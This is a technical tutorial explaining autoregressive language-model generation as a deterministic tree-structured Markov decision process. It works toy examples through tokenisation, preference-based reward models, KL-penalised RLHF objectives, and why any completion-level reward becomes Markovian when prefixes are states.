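# Autoregressive text generation as a deterministic tree-structured Markov decision process

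## The reinforcement learning terms needed

In autoregressive text generation, a language model produces text one small unit at a time, drawing each unit at random from probabilities that depend on all the text before it. Most large language models in use today work this way. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions and the numerical rewards they earn. Developers routinely use it to adjust a language model after its first training on large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning problems are standardly described as Markov decision processes. Text generation is such a process, with the text so far as the current situation and the next unit as the decision. This process is unusually simple because each decision has exactly one outcome and the possible texts branch out from the prompt like a tree. Several theorems about when two rewards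 are equivalent become simpler in such a process, and they are directly relevant to training language models.

### Tokens and the chain rule

The units are tokens, which are usually whole words or pieces of words. Most systems choose their tokens by byte-pair encoding, a compression method. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates it with the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, so the algorithm replaces it with a new symbol, d, and the string becomes dcddc. The most common pair is then dc, which the algorithm replaces with e to give ede. The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, while the vocabulary has grown from three symbols to five. On large collections of English text, the same procedure expands an alphabet of around a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words are a single token.

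The text that the model receives is the prompt, x. The token sequence that it writes in reply is the completion, y = (y₁, …, y_T). At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already written. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear gives the probability of the whole completion, by the chain rule of probability:

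π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Writing a text's probability as a product of next-token probabilities involves no approximation. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a language model as any probability distribution over finite strings and recovers the next-token probabilities by division. For example, the probability of "cat" after "the" is the probability that a text begins with "the cat" divided by the probability that it begins with "the". The last factor in the product is the probability of y_T, the special end-of-sequence token, given the tokens before it. Without this factor, the product would be the probability that a text *begins* with these words, which is larger than the probability that it consists of them and then stops.

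Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, assume that generation stops with probability one, and note that developers enforce this with a maximum length. They also point out that a model must sample a completion token by token but can score a finished one in a single pass, so π(y | x) takes little compute to obtain for any existing completion.

A toy case makes these quantities concrete. There is one prompt and there are two tokens, a and b, and every completion has exactly two tokens, so the length limit does the work of the end-of-sequence token. A reference model gives each token probability 1/2 at each step. Each finished completion also has a completion reward R(x,y), a single number for its quality:

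| Completion | Probability under the reference model | Reward R |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4 | 2 |
| ab | 1/4 | 0 |
| ba | 1/4 | 1 |
| bb | 1/4 | 1 |

Starting with a is a gamble here, since the second token decides between the best and the worst result. Starting with b is safe.

### States, actions and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a system that moves between states depending on the actions chosen. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023), which studies how precisely data can determine a reward function, uses a definition with six parts. The first two are a set of states S and a set of actions A. Transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. A distribution μ₀ determines the initial state, a reward function r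 assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Some states are terminal, meaning that the process stays there once it arrives and earns no further reward. The reward is written r(s, a, s′) because it can depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. When an action can lead to only one next state, s and a already determine s′, so r(s, a) is enough.

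"Markov" means that the past matters only through the present state. For transitions, this means that P depends only on the current s and a. Rewards must meet a separate condition, which is that the immediate reward for a given state and action is the same "regardless of the history of states traversed in the past", as *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) puts it. Many natural tasks violate this condition. Suppose a robot earns a point for reaching an office only if it has already been to the coffee machine, but its state records only its location. The same state and action can then earn either one point or nothing. Whether a reward is Markovian depends on how much the state records, so this reward becomes Markovian if the state also records whether the robot has visited the machine. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove extended MDPs to cover non-Markovian rewards in 1996. *Reinforcement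 Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes such a reward, in its most general form, as a function on all finite histories of states and actions, which is too unwieldy for practical use. Most work therefore considers only histories that a finite machine can summarise.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model is a policy in this sense, with tokens as actions, which is why the same letter π serves for both. Running a policy from an initial state produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is its total discounted reward:

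G = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The value function is the expected return from a state when the policy π makes all the choices. The Q-function is the expected return when the first action is fixed and π makes the choices after it:

V_π(s) = E[G | s₀ = s]

Q_π(s, a) = E[G | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

The Bellman equations express V_π and Q_π in terms of each other. V_π(s) is the average of Q_π(s, a) over the actions that π might take in s, and Q_π(s, a) is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected V_π of the next state. The advantage, Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from the initial states.

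In the toy case, the state is the text so far, and the reward arrives with the second token. If the reference model chooses the tokens, the value at the prompt is the average of the four rewards, (2 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1. Starting with *a* has a Q-value of (2 + 0)/2 = 1, and starting with *b* also has a Q-value of 1, so the reference model's Q-function ranks them equally. If the policy is changed only so that it always follows a first *a* with another *a*, the Q-value of starting with *a* rises to 2, while that of starting with *b* stays at 1. The reward is the same in both cases, so a Q-value depends on the policy that chooses the later tokens as well as on the reward.

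Skalse and colleagues take γ strictly between 0 and 1, which keeps the return finite when a trajectory never ends. But completions end, and work on language models generally sets γ = 1. For instance, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) presents its algorithm for any γ but only uses it with γ = 1. With γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards, and a reward counts the same whether it arrives at the first token or the last.

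### Rewards from comparisons

For some prompts, a program can compute the completion reward by checking a mathematical answer or running code against its tests. Helpfulness and tone have no such test, and people find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to write an ideal reply or score one, so developers collect comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human judgements on model replies. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such facts can change and are worth checking. The annotator preferred the second reply. The record contains the prompt, the two completions and the choice, but not how much better the preferred reply was.

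Developers also extract pairs from longer rankings. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure OpenAI used, in which annotators ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt. This yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

To get from choices to numbers one needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results. It assumes that each completion has a score and that only the difference between two scores affects the choice:

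P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp R(x,y₁) / (exp R(x,y₁) + exp R(x,y₂)) = σ(R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In the toy case R(aa) − R(ba) = 2 − 1 = 1, so an annotator who follows the model prefers aa to ba with probability σ(1), about 0.73. Between ba and bb, which have equal rewards, the same annotator chooses each with probability 1/2. A reward difference of one unit always corresponds to odds of e to 1, about 2.7 to 1, in favour of the better completion.

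Fitting the model reverses this calculation. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the resulting reward model to give high probability to the annotators' choices. For a pair with winner y_w and loser y_l, the training loss is −log σ(R(x,y_w) − R(x,y_l)).

The choice model makes a strong assumption about people by placing every reply to a prompt on one scale. Liu and colleagues stress that human feedback is noisy and differs from one annotator to the next, and Wang and colleagues report that in one Anthropic project the crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time. A model that predicts probabilities can treat some of this disagreement as chance, but a single score cannot represent two groups of annotators with opposite tastes.

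### Reward with a penalty for drift

The obvious aim is to find a policy with the highest expected reward, but pursuing this aim alone causes problems because the reward model is only an estimate and is least reliable on text unlike its training data. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The two models' scores agreed early in training but diverged at high reward, where the first model scored the policies higher than the second did. Larger reward models were more robust.

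The common remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio of the two models' probabilities over completions that the trained policy writes:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))], with y drawn from π(· | x)

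It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and it becomes infinite if π ever writes something to which π_ref gives probability zero. With prompts x drawn from a distribution D, the training objective is

maximise over π:  E[R(x,y)] − β · E[KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))]

where β > 0 sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the second term: it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Their own method, DPO, pursues the same objective without fitting a separate reward model.

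In the toy case with β = 1, a policy that always writes aa earns a reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/(1/4)) = log 4, about 1.39, so its score after the penalty is 0.61. The reference model has an average reward of 1 and no penalty, so at this β training the policy to always write aa is worse than not training it. At β = 0.1 the penalty falls to 0.14, and always writing aa scores 1.86, compared with 1 for the reference model. For any positive β, the best policy gives aa the highest probability but still gives some to the other three completions.

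This objective is defined over whole completions, but the model writes tokens, so *SeeUPO* (2026) distinguishes two descriptions of the same training, sequence-level and token-level reinforcement learning. At the sequence level, the prompt is the state, the entire completion is one action, and the process then ends. Such a one-step problem is usually called a contextual bandit. At the token level, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is zero at every step until the end-of-sequence token, when it is R(x,y). Both descriptions give every policy the same score. The expected rewards match because, as Han and Hu show, the step rewards along a completion add up to R(x,y). The penalties match because the chain rule turns the log of a product into a sum of logs, so that with γ = 1, as Brown and colleagues note, the KL divergence over completions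 equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. For the policy that always writes aa, for example, the divergence is log 2 at each of the two tokens and log 4 over the completion. Developers often use both descriptions in a single training run. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, call it a contradiction that standard practice fits the reward to whole completions, as in a bandit, but then learns values and optimises the policy token by token.

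## The tree of prefixes as a decision process

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues set out the token-level description as a Markov decision process with five parts. The states are prefixes, and a prefix s consists of the prompt plus all the tokens written so far. The actions are the tokens of the vocabulary. A transition function appends the chosen token to the prefix:

f(s, a) = (s, a)

The initial states are prompts, drawn from some distribution over prompts. Appending the end-of-sequence token leads to a terminal state. Each step has a reward r(s, a), a number for appending token a to prefix s.

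Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* and find that most current training uses this process, with the whole vocabulary available at every step. For Meta's Llama-3 models, that means about 128,000 actions in every state. Some systems allow fewer by using constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break a required format, such as the grammar of a programming language. This removes some of the possible texts but doesn't otherwise change the process.

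### Ending the text

The transition rule doesn't limit the length of a text, so the definition needs a separate limit. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, allow at most T tokens, counting the end-of-sequence token. A language model computes a score for every possible next token, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. At step T, Blondel and colleagues set the score of end-of-sequence to 0 and every other score to −∞. End-of-sequence then has probability 1, since exp(0) = 1 and exp(−∞) = 0.

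With this rule, the probabilities of all finished completions add up to 1. Suppose the vocabulary contains a, b and end-of-sequence, each with probability 1/3, and that T = 3. A completion ends at the first step with probability 1/3 and at the second with probability 2/3 · 1/3 = 2/9. The remaining 4/9 reaches the third step, where the rule forces end-of-sequence, so the total is 3/9 + 2/9 + 4/9 = 1. Without the rule, only a third of that 4/9 would end at the third step. Completions of up to three tokens would then have a total probability of 19/27, and longer ones would have the rest.

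Training software can also stop at the limit without adding an end-of-sequence token, in which case the truncated prefix is a terminal state. ThinkPrune, one of the methods Yang and colleagues describe, gives zero reward to any completion longer than a cutoff and lowers the cutoff each training round, so the model learns to shorten its reasoning.

### The tree and its size

Drawing an edge for each token that can follow each prefix gives the prefix tree of a prompt. *Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) defines it formally, taking its name from the trie, a data structure that stores strings by their shared beginnings. Each edge has a weight, the model's probability for that token after that prefix, and the weights on the edges leaving a node add up to 1. Multiplying the weights along a path from the root gives the probability of the text at its end, which is the chain rule again. The two-token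 example from the previous section has this tree:

```
x ─┬─ a ─┬─ aa    R = 2
   │     └─ ab    R = 0
   └─ b ─┬─ ba    R = 1
         └─ bb    R = 1
```

The tree for two-token completions from a two-token vocabulary has seven states (the prompt, two one-token prefixes and four finished completions) and six edges. Every state except the prompt has exactly one incoming edge, so a prefix tree always has one fewer edge than states. If the model could also generate an end-of-sequence token at any step, and had to generate it at the third, each of the seven states would have an added child state, its finished version, giving the tree 14 states and 13 edges.

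Realistic trees are far larger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and completions of exactly 100 tokens, the number of completions is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹

and all the shorter prefixes together add only about one state for every 50,000 completions. No computer can store a value for each state, and a training run meets almost none of them. Any method that needs a value for a prefix has to estimate it by generalising from other prefixes. Exact calculations that sum over all completions are also impossible at this scale, which is why Blondel and colleagues check their theorems on synthetic models with tiny vocabularies and short texts.

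Most of these completions are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026), a paper on adding new words to a model's vocabulary, assumes that syntax and meaning leave far fewer plausible next tokens than the vocabulary contains. But even ten plausible tokens per step would give 10¹⁰⁰ plausible completions of 100 tokens. The implausible branches also stay in the tree, because the exponential of a finite score is never zero.

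### Four properties

Four properties of this process do most of the work in later results, and each holds for its own reason.

The state is defined as the whole text so far. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why a shorter state is not enough in general. In their example, the latest word, "brown", would not be a Markov state by itself, because the probabilities of the next word also depend on the words before it.

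Transitions are deterministic because appending a given token to a given prefix has only one possible result. The model draws its tokens at random, but Yang and colleagues point out that all of this randomness lies in the policy. Anyone can therefore return the process to an earlier state by giving the model the same prefix again, which is rarely possible with a physical robot. The model does not choose text that users or tools insert partway through, so any randomness in that text lies outside the policy.

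Only one path from the prompt leads to each state. Deleting the last token of a prefix gives the only state that could have come before it, and repeating this recovers the whole path. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) calls the general condition history-injectivity, meaning that the current state determines the history that produced it.

This property depends on recording in each state where the prompt ends. Suppose that one prompt is "Name a city" and another is "Name a city in". If a state were only a string of tokens, a model that started from the shorter prompt and wrote "in" would arrive at the initial state of the longer one. With the end of the prompt recorded, the two states are distinct and each prompt has its own tree. The length limit also depends on this information, because it is measured from the end of the prompt.

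In one of their formulations, Blondel and colleagues connect every finished completion to a single shared end node. This is harmless because the connecting edges have zero reward and nothing happens afterwards. Treating each finished completion as its own terminal state, as in the drawing above, is simpler.

Finally, every path has finite length because of the limit T. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) includes this limit in its definition of the process as a token budget H. Without a limit, whether texts end depends on the model. A model eventually stops with probability 1 if its stopping probability always exceeds some fixed positive number. Chan and colleagues state that it is enough for end-of-sequence to have a probability above zero at every step, but this condition is too weak. If the probability of stopping is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at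 the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, it is always positive, yet the text has probability 1/2 of never ending.

### Deterministic processes with merging paths

It is easy to run determinism and the absence of merging together, because text has both. Neither implies the other. As *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* notes, a process with random transitions is still a tree if its state records every outcome, while a robot arm can reach the same joint positions by many different movements. All four combinations exist:

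| | Paths never merge | Paths can merge |
|---|---|---|
| Each action has one outcome | Text, with the prefix as the state | An idealised robot arm, with its joint positions as the state |
| Outcomes are random | A dice game, with the record of all rolls and moves as the state | The same dice game, with the position on the board as the state |

Rafailov and colleagues describe another deterministic case in an appendix on diffusion models, which generate an image by refining noise step by step. They define the state as the prompt, the current image and the step number, and the action as the next image. Each action has exactly one outcome. But the state omits the earlier images, so two runs that pass through different intermediate images can reach the same state.

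Blondel and colleagues correctly observe that a process which only appends tokens cannot visit a state twice. This is a weaker property than the states forming a tree, where paths never merge. Someone who walks only north or east on a street grid never returns to a corner, but can still reach most corners by several routes.

Merging prefixes into one state can discard information that the reward depends on, as the two-token example shows. Suppose the state recorded only how many tokens the model had written and how many of them were a. Transitions would still be deterministic and the process would still end after two steps, but ab and ba would become one state, leaving six states and six edges. Any score that depended only on the final state would be the same for ab and ba, although their rewards are 0 and 1.

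Whether paths merge therefore depends on how one describes the states. A program that picks a set of objects one at a time can reach the same set in many orders. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* describes a convention that turns such problems into trees by fixing in advance which part of the solution each decision fills in. The program still chooses what to put there, but it can reach each partial solution by only one path. Text needs no such convention because the order of the tokens is already part of the text.

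### Where the definition came from

Researchers described prefixes as states before reinforcement learning became a routine part of training large language models. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) remark in the background section of *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* that an autoregressive network for sequence prediction is, in reinforcement learning terms, a policy whose actions are symbols and whose states are sequence prefixes. They make the point in one sentence and do not present it as a discovery.

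They wanted to draw samples from an energy-based model, which assigns a score to each whole sequence but cannot generate one directly. They trained an autoregressive model to imitate it, using a method close to the standard ones for training policies, and tested it on strings of 30 binary digits that had to contain a fixed pattern. Each training update used the score and probability of an entire sequence, so the prefix states played little part and the one-step description would have worked as well.

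Much of the later work on human feedback used the one-step description. In 2024, Chan and colleagues departed from it because it gives no feedback on individual tokens. They credit Ramamurthy and colleagues with a similar token-level set-up. In Chan and colleagues' version, the state is a context window with a fixed number of slots. Each action fills the first empty slot, and the process ends at a stop token or when the window is full. Filled slots never change, so the state is the prefix in another notation.

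Rafailov and colleagues, also in 2024, use the plain prefix as the state and call the process a "deterministic tree-structured LLM MDP". They prove a correspondence between rewards and a kind of Q-function, and their proof relies on the tree structure, in which the process can never return to an earlier state.

### Cases that strain the definition

Real systems often work with something other than the complete token sequence. Which properties survive depends on what one counts as the state:

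| State | Full history | Deterministic | No merging | Finite length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A window that drops old tokens | No | Yes | No | Only with a separate counter |
| The whole text, with a model that receives only the last n tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The prompt and a summary of what followed | No | Depends on who writes the summary | No | Only with a separate counter |
| The string of characters | No | Yes | No | Only with a separate counter |

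When a text outgrows the context window, developers often keep only its most recent part, as Yang and colleagues note. If the state is a window of two tokens, each action still has one outcome. For example, appending b to aa gives ab. But the texts aab and bab both lead to the window ab, so the state can't distinguish them. The process can also return to an earlier state, since appending a to ab gives ba, and then appending b gives ab again. The window doesn't contain the number of tokens written so far, so the rule that forces end-of-sequence at step T needs a counter. Adding the counter to the state prevents such cycles, because the count only increases, but aab and bab still lead to the same state.

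The tree can still describe a model that receives only the last n tokens. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* treats such a model as a Markov chain of order n, in which the next token depends only on the previous n. If the state is those n tokens, paths merge as they do in the window of two. If the state is still the full text, all four properties hold, and the limited context instead restricts the policy, which must give the same next-token probabilities after any two prefixes that end in the same n tokens.

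This can prevent the model from following the best policy. Suppose one prompt asks for a story with a happy ending and another for a sad one, and both instructions have dropped out of the window. If the last n tokens of the two stories are the same, the model must continue both in the same way, even though the rewards for the two prompts differ. The tree is unchanged, but it contains good combinations of choices that this model cannot make.

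Summaries raise the same issue in agents, which are systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks. Yang and colleagues describe one method that periodically summarizes the agent's past interactions and restarts it from the original prompt plus the summary. In another, PENCIL, the model erases intermediate reasoning once it is no longer needed. Two different derivations of the same result can then leave identical text, so their paths merge. This is partly intended, since discarding text frees space. The state can also get shorter, so its length no longer indicates how long the process has been running.

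The transition to a summary is deterministic if the model writes the summary token by token, because those tokens are ordinary actions and deleting the older text has only one outcome. If a separate model writes the summary by random sampling, the same action can lead to different next states. Defining the state as a complete log of everything the agent wrote and received would restore the history and keep different paths in separate states, but transitions to randomly sampled summaries would still be random. The model would still receive only the shortened context. Experiments are needed to determine whether compact states make learning easier.

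The definition still holds when a string can be tokenised in several ways, but it is easy to misapply. In the byte-pair example of the previous section, d stands for ab and e stands for dc, so the string abc has three spellings: e, d followed by c, and a followed by b and c. The longer string abcababc has 3 · 2 · 3 = 18 spellings. These are 18 different paths in the tree, with 18 different endings, because distinct token sequences are distinct prefixes, as *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* states.

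Paths merge only if the state is the string of characters. That state also omits information that affects the next token, since a model can give different probabilities after e than after a, b and c, even though both produce the same string. This state needs a counter too, because tokens differ in length, so the number of characters does not determine the number of steps taken.

The difference matters for calculating probabilities. The probability that a model writes the string abcababc is the sum of the probabilities of all 18 paths, so the probability of any one path is smaller unless the others have probability zero. A similar error can occur in training if the software stores only the characters and tokenises them again later. If the model wrote abcababc by a path other than ede, the standard procedure would still return ede, and the software would compute probabilities for a path that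 the model never took.

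## Why any reward on a whole completion becomes Markovian

People usually judge a text as a whole. Whether a story is coherent or a proof is valid may depend on words that are pages apart, so developers define rewards on finished completions. Reinforcement learning algorithms, however, are designed for a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action. If the state is the prefix, every completion reward is Markovian.

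### From the whole text to the last step

Let R(x,y) be any function of the prompt and the finished completion, however complicated. The argument has four steps:

1. Because the state s is a prefix, just before the last token it contains the whole text except that token.
2. The last state s and the last token a together determine x and y, so R(x,y) is a function of s and a.
3. Define a step reward r(s,a) that equals R(x,y) if appending a to s finishes the completion y, and equals 0 otherwise. It depends only on the current state and action, so it is Markovian.
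4. Every completion ends, and with γ = 1 its return is 0 + … + 0 + R(x,y) = R(x,y).

Since every completion's return equals its original reward, every policy's expected return equals its expected original reward. The argument uses only two of the tree's four properties: the state contains the full history, and every completion has finite length. It also works with a discount factor γ below 1. Discounting multiplies the reward at step t by γ^(t−1), but the prefix determines t, so we can define r to include division by that factor.

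R must be a function of the text. If raters disagree about the same completion, their average score can serve as R. A score for how much a completion differs from the others in its training batch does not qualify, because the same text would get a different score in another batch.

Blondel and colleagues rely on this argument when they assume, without loss of generality, that a completion reward is a sum of step rewards. Many other step rewards have the same sum. In the standard training setup that Rafailov and colleagues describe, every token earns β log π_ref(a | s), which is part of the penalty for drift, and the last token also earns R(x,y).

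Suppose a completion earns 1 if its last word repeats its first, and 0 otherwise, so "rain follows rain" earns 1 and "snow follows rain" earns 0. Suppose also that each word is one token and the state is only the latest word. Both texts then end with the same action, end-of-sequence, in the same state, "rain", so that step must earn the same reward in both. A bonus for starting with "rain" doesn't help, because "rain follows snow" would earn it too. If the states are prefixes instead, the two texts end in different states, so r can be 1 for ending the text after "rain follows rain" and 0 for ending it after "snow follows rain".

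Outside text, as with the robot and the coffee machine, someone usually has to work out what the state should record. The algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* instead use records of which runs earned a reward to learn a finite automaton that tracks the condition for the reward. They then add the automaton's state to the agent's state. In text generation, the prefix already contains everything such an automaton could track.

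### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies which tasks Markov rewards can express when the states are fixed in advance and need not record the past. It considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories of a given length. A reward expresses a task if the resulting values or returns have the required order. The paper proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but no Markov reward makes those four better than all the others.

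A smaller example shows why. An agent passes through two states, s₀ and then s₁, and chooses action a or b in each. The task is to choose different actions in the two states, so the trajectories ab and ba are good, and aa and bb are bad. Whatever the step rewards are, the returns satisfy

G(ab) + G(ba) = G(aa) + G(bb)

because each side contains the same four step rewards: those for a and b in s₀, and those for a and b in s₁. If both good trajectories had higher returns than both bad ones, the left side would be larger. The rule about repeating the first word fails for the same reason when the state is only the latest word, with the good and bad cases exchanged.

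Abel and colleagues also measured how common such tasks are. They generated small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. They then used a linear program to find a suitable reward for each set or establish that none existed. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The environments are tiny, but the result suggests that inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived examples.

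With prefixes as states, the single state s₁ becomes two, one after a and one after b. The step reward can then be 1 for writing b after a or a after b, and 0 otherwise. Storing the history in this way lets a Markovian reward represent any consistent ordering of a prompt's completions, even one with ties or uncompared pairs. Because there are finitely many completions, one can number them from worst to best in a way that respects the ordering and use each completion's number as its reward R.

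It does not remove it for every ordering of policies. Suppose a developer would accept a model that answers every prompt in English or one that answers every prompt in French, but not one that mixes the two. With two equally common prompts, there are four ways to assign languages, and the same cancellation occurs:

J(English, English) + J(French, French) = J(English, French) + J(French, English)

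where J is the expected reward. No R can rank both consistent models above both inconsistent ones. The state records the history of one completion, not what the model writes in reply to other prompts.

Another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples also still applies, but it matters less. It concerns two policies that differ only in a state that neither reaches. In the two-token tree, a policy that always writes aa never reaches b, so changing what it would do there can't change its expected reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) excludes such tasks by assuming that policies with the same distribution of outcomes are equally good.

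### The cost of never returning to a state

Any process becomes Markovian if its state is its entire history, so we learn little about text from the Markov property alone. Abel and colleagues set history-based rewards aside partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. A learner in a maze can store the value of a corner in a table and reuse it whenever it reaches that corner, by whatever route. In a prefix tree, no state recurs within a completion, and two completions share states only until they diverge. A table of values therefore doesn't generalise from one prefix to another, even if they differ by a single word.

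With ten possible words and texts of exactly six words, the repeated-word rule has 100,000 five-word prefixes and ten ways to finish each, so a table needs 1,000,000 entries for the last step alone. If the state recorded only the first word and the number of words written, the last step would need 100 entries. The reward is Markovian in both cases, but the smaller state builds in the fact that the middle words don't affect the reward.

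With prefixes as states, all of this generalisation has to come from the neural network. The network uses the same parameters for every prefix, so training on one prefix also changes its outputs for others. It may learn to ignore the middle words, but the definition of the process doesn't guarantee this.

Long histories also take more computation, which grows with the square of the context length in models that use attention to relate each token to the ones before it. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) avoids this growth by having the model reason in fixed-size chunks of, for example, 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the software clears the context and starts again from a fresh prompt and a short passage carried over from the previous chunk, such as its last few tokens. The model has to learn to put whatever it will need into that passage, and total computation grows only in proportion to the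 length of the reasoning.

A reward for a correct final answer can remain Markovian under this scheme if the question stays in the prompt. The repeated-word reward remains Markovian only if the model keeps copying the first word into the carried-over passage. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) likewise argues that Markov states could help models get past a plateau in current training. Both papers use "Markov" for states that leave out unneeded history, which the Markov property itself does not require.

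### Why expected reward cannot favour a mixture

However complicated R is, the objective is still an average over completions:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) R(x,y)

This expression is linear in the probabilities π(y | x). A policy that writes aa half the time and ab half the time has expected reward ½R(aa) + ½R(ab), which can't exceed the larger of R(aa) and R(ab), so under any R the even mixture is no better than the better of always writing aa and always writing ab. If the two rewards are equal, all mixtures of aa and ab are equally good. A longer history would not change this, because the prefix records what the model has written in this completion, not how often it would have written something else.

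Bowling and colleagues trace this limit to an assumption about preferences. They start from a ranking of probability distributions over histories and apply four axioms from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. The ranking must compare every pair of distributions (completeness) and contain no cycles (transitivity). If one distribution ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must be exactly as good as it (continuity). Mixing two distributions with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not change their order (independence). A ranking satisfies all four axioms exactly when it orders distributions by the expected value of some utility function u. The change in u at each step can then serve as that step's reward, but this reward generally depends on the whole history.

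Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to obtain a reward that depends only on the latest step. Under this axiom, adding the same step before two possible futures can weaken the preference between them but not reverse it. The task of choosing different actions violates the axiom, because b is better after a and a is better after b. With prefixes as states, the fifth axiom is unnecessary. The other four still apply, and preferring an even mixture of aa and ab to both of them violates the independence axiom. If aa is at least as good as ab, mixing each equally with aa must preserve that order, so aa is at least as good as the mixture.

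### Diversity and multiple aims

Suppose users ask a model to name a random city and the developer wants variety. Whatever R is, some policy that always names the same city achieves the highest possible expected reward. If every city gets the same reward, a policy that varies its answers scores as well as one that doesn't, but no better.

The penalty for drift can make a mixture of completions score higher than any one of them alone, because the penalty is not linear in the policy's probabilities. In the two-token example, if the reward of ab changes from 0 to 2, aa and ab are equally good. At β = 1, always writing aa or always writing ab scores about 0.61 after the penalty, while an even mixture of the two scores 2 − log 2 ≈ 1.31. In their objective, Rafailov and colleagues split the penalty into a step reward, β log π_ref(a | s), and a bonus of β times the policy's entropy, which measures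 how spread out its choices are. The step reward is fixed, so the linear limit applies to it, but no fixed R can reproduce the entropy bonus, because that bonus depends on the policy's probabilities.

However, an entropy term cannot replace missing memory. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a two-state example of a policy ordering that neither Markov rewards nor regularised reinforcement learning, which includes such penalties, can express. Reward machines, which add finite memory to the reward, can express it.

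Combining several aims can also create a preference for mixtures. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that when an objective depends on the expected values of several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce its ranking of policies only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does so. Maximising the lowest of the expected values fails this test except in special cases. Suppose that aa scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for friendliness, and ab scores the reverse. Each pure policy has a lowest average of 0, while the even mixture averages ½ on both scores and so ranks higher. A developer could instead set R to the lower of the two scores for each completion. This is a valid completion reward, but it represents a different aim, since aa, ab and their mixture are then all worth 0.

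Limits on averages raise the same problem. Suppose replies may average at most 100 tokens, and the choice is between a 150-token reply of quality 3 and a 50-token reply of quality 1. Always writing the long reply breaks the limit. Choosing between them at random with equal probability meets it with an average quality of 2, which is better than always writing the short one. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example with four two-step histories, the same shape as the two-token tree, and show that the constraint violates independence.

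### Risk

A risk-averse person may prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often represent this attitude by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the payoff. The certain option is then worth √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble (√11)/2 ≈ 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards can't generally express such a transformation of the return. For discount factors of at least 0.5, if two rewards rank all conceivable infinite trajectories in the same order, one return must equal a positive constant times the other, plus a constant.

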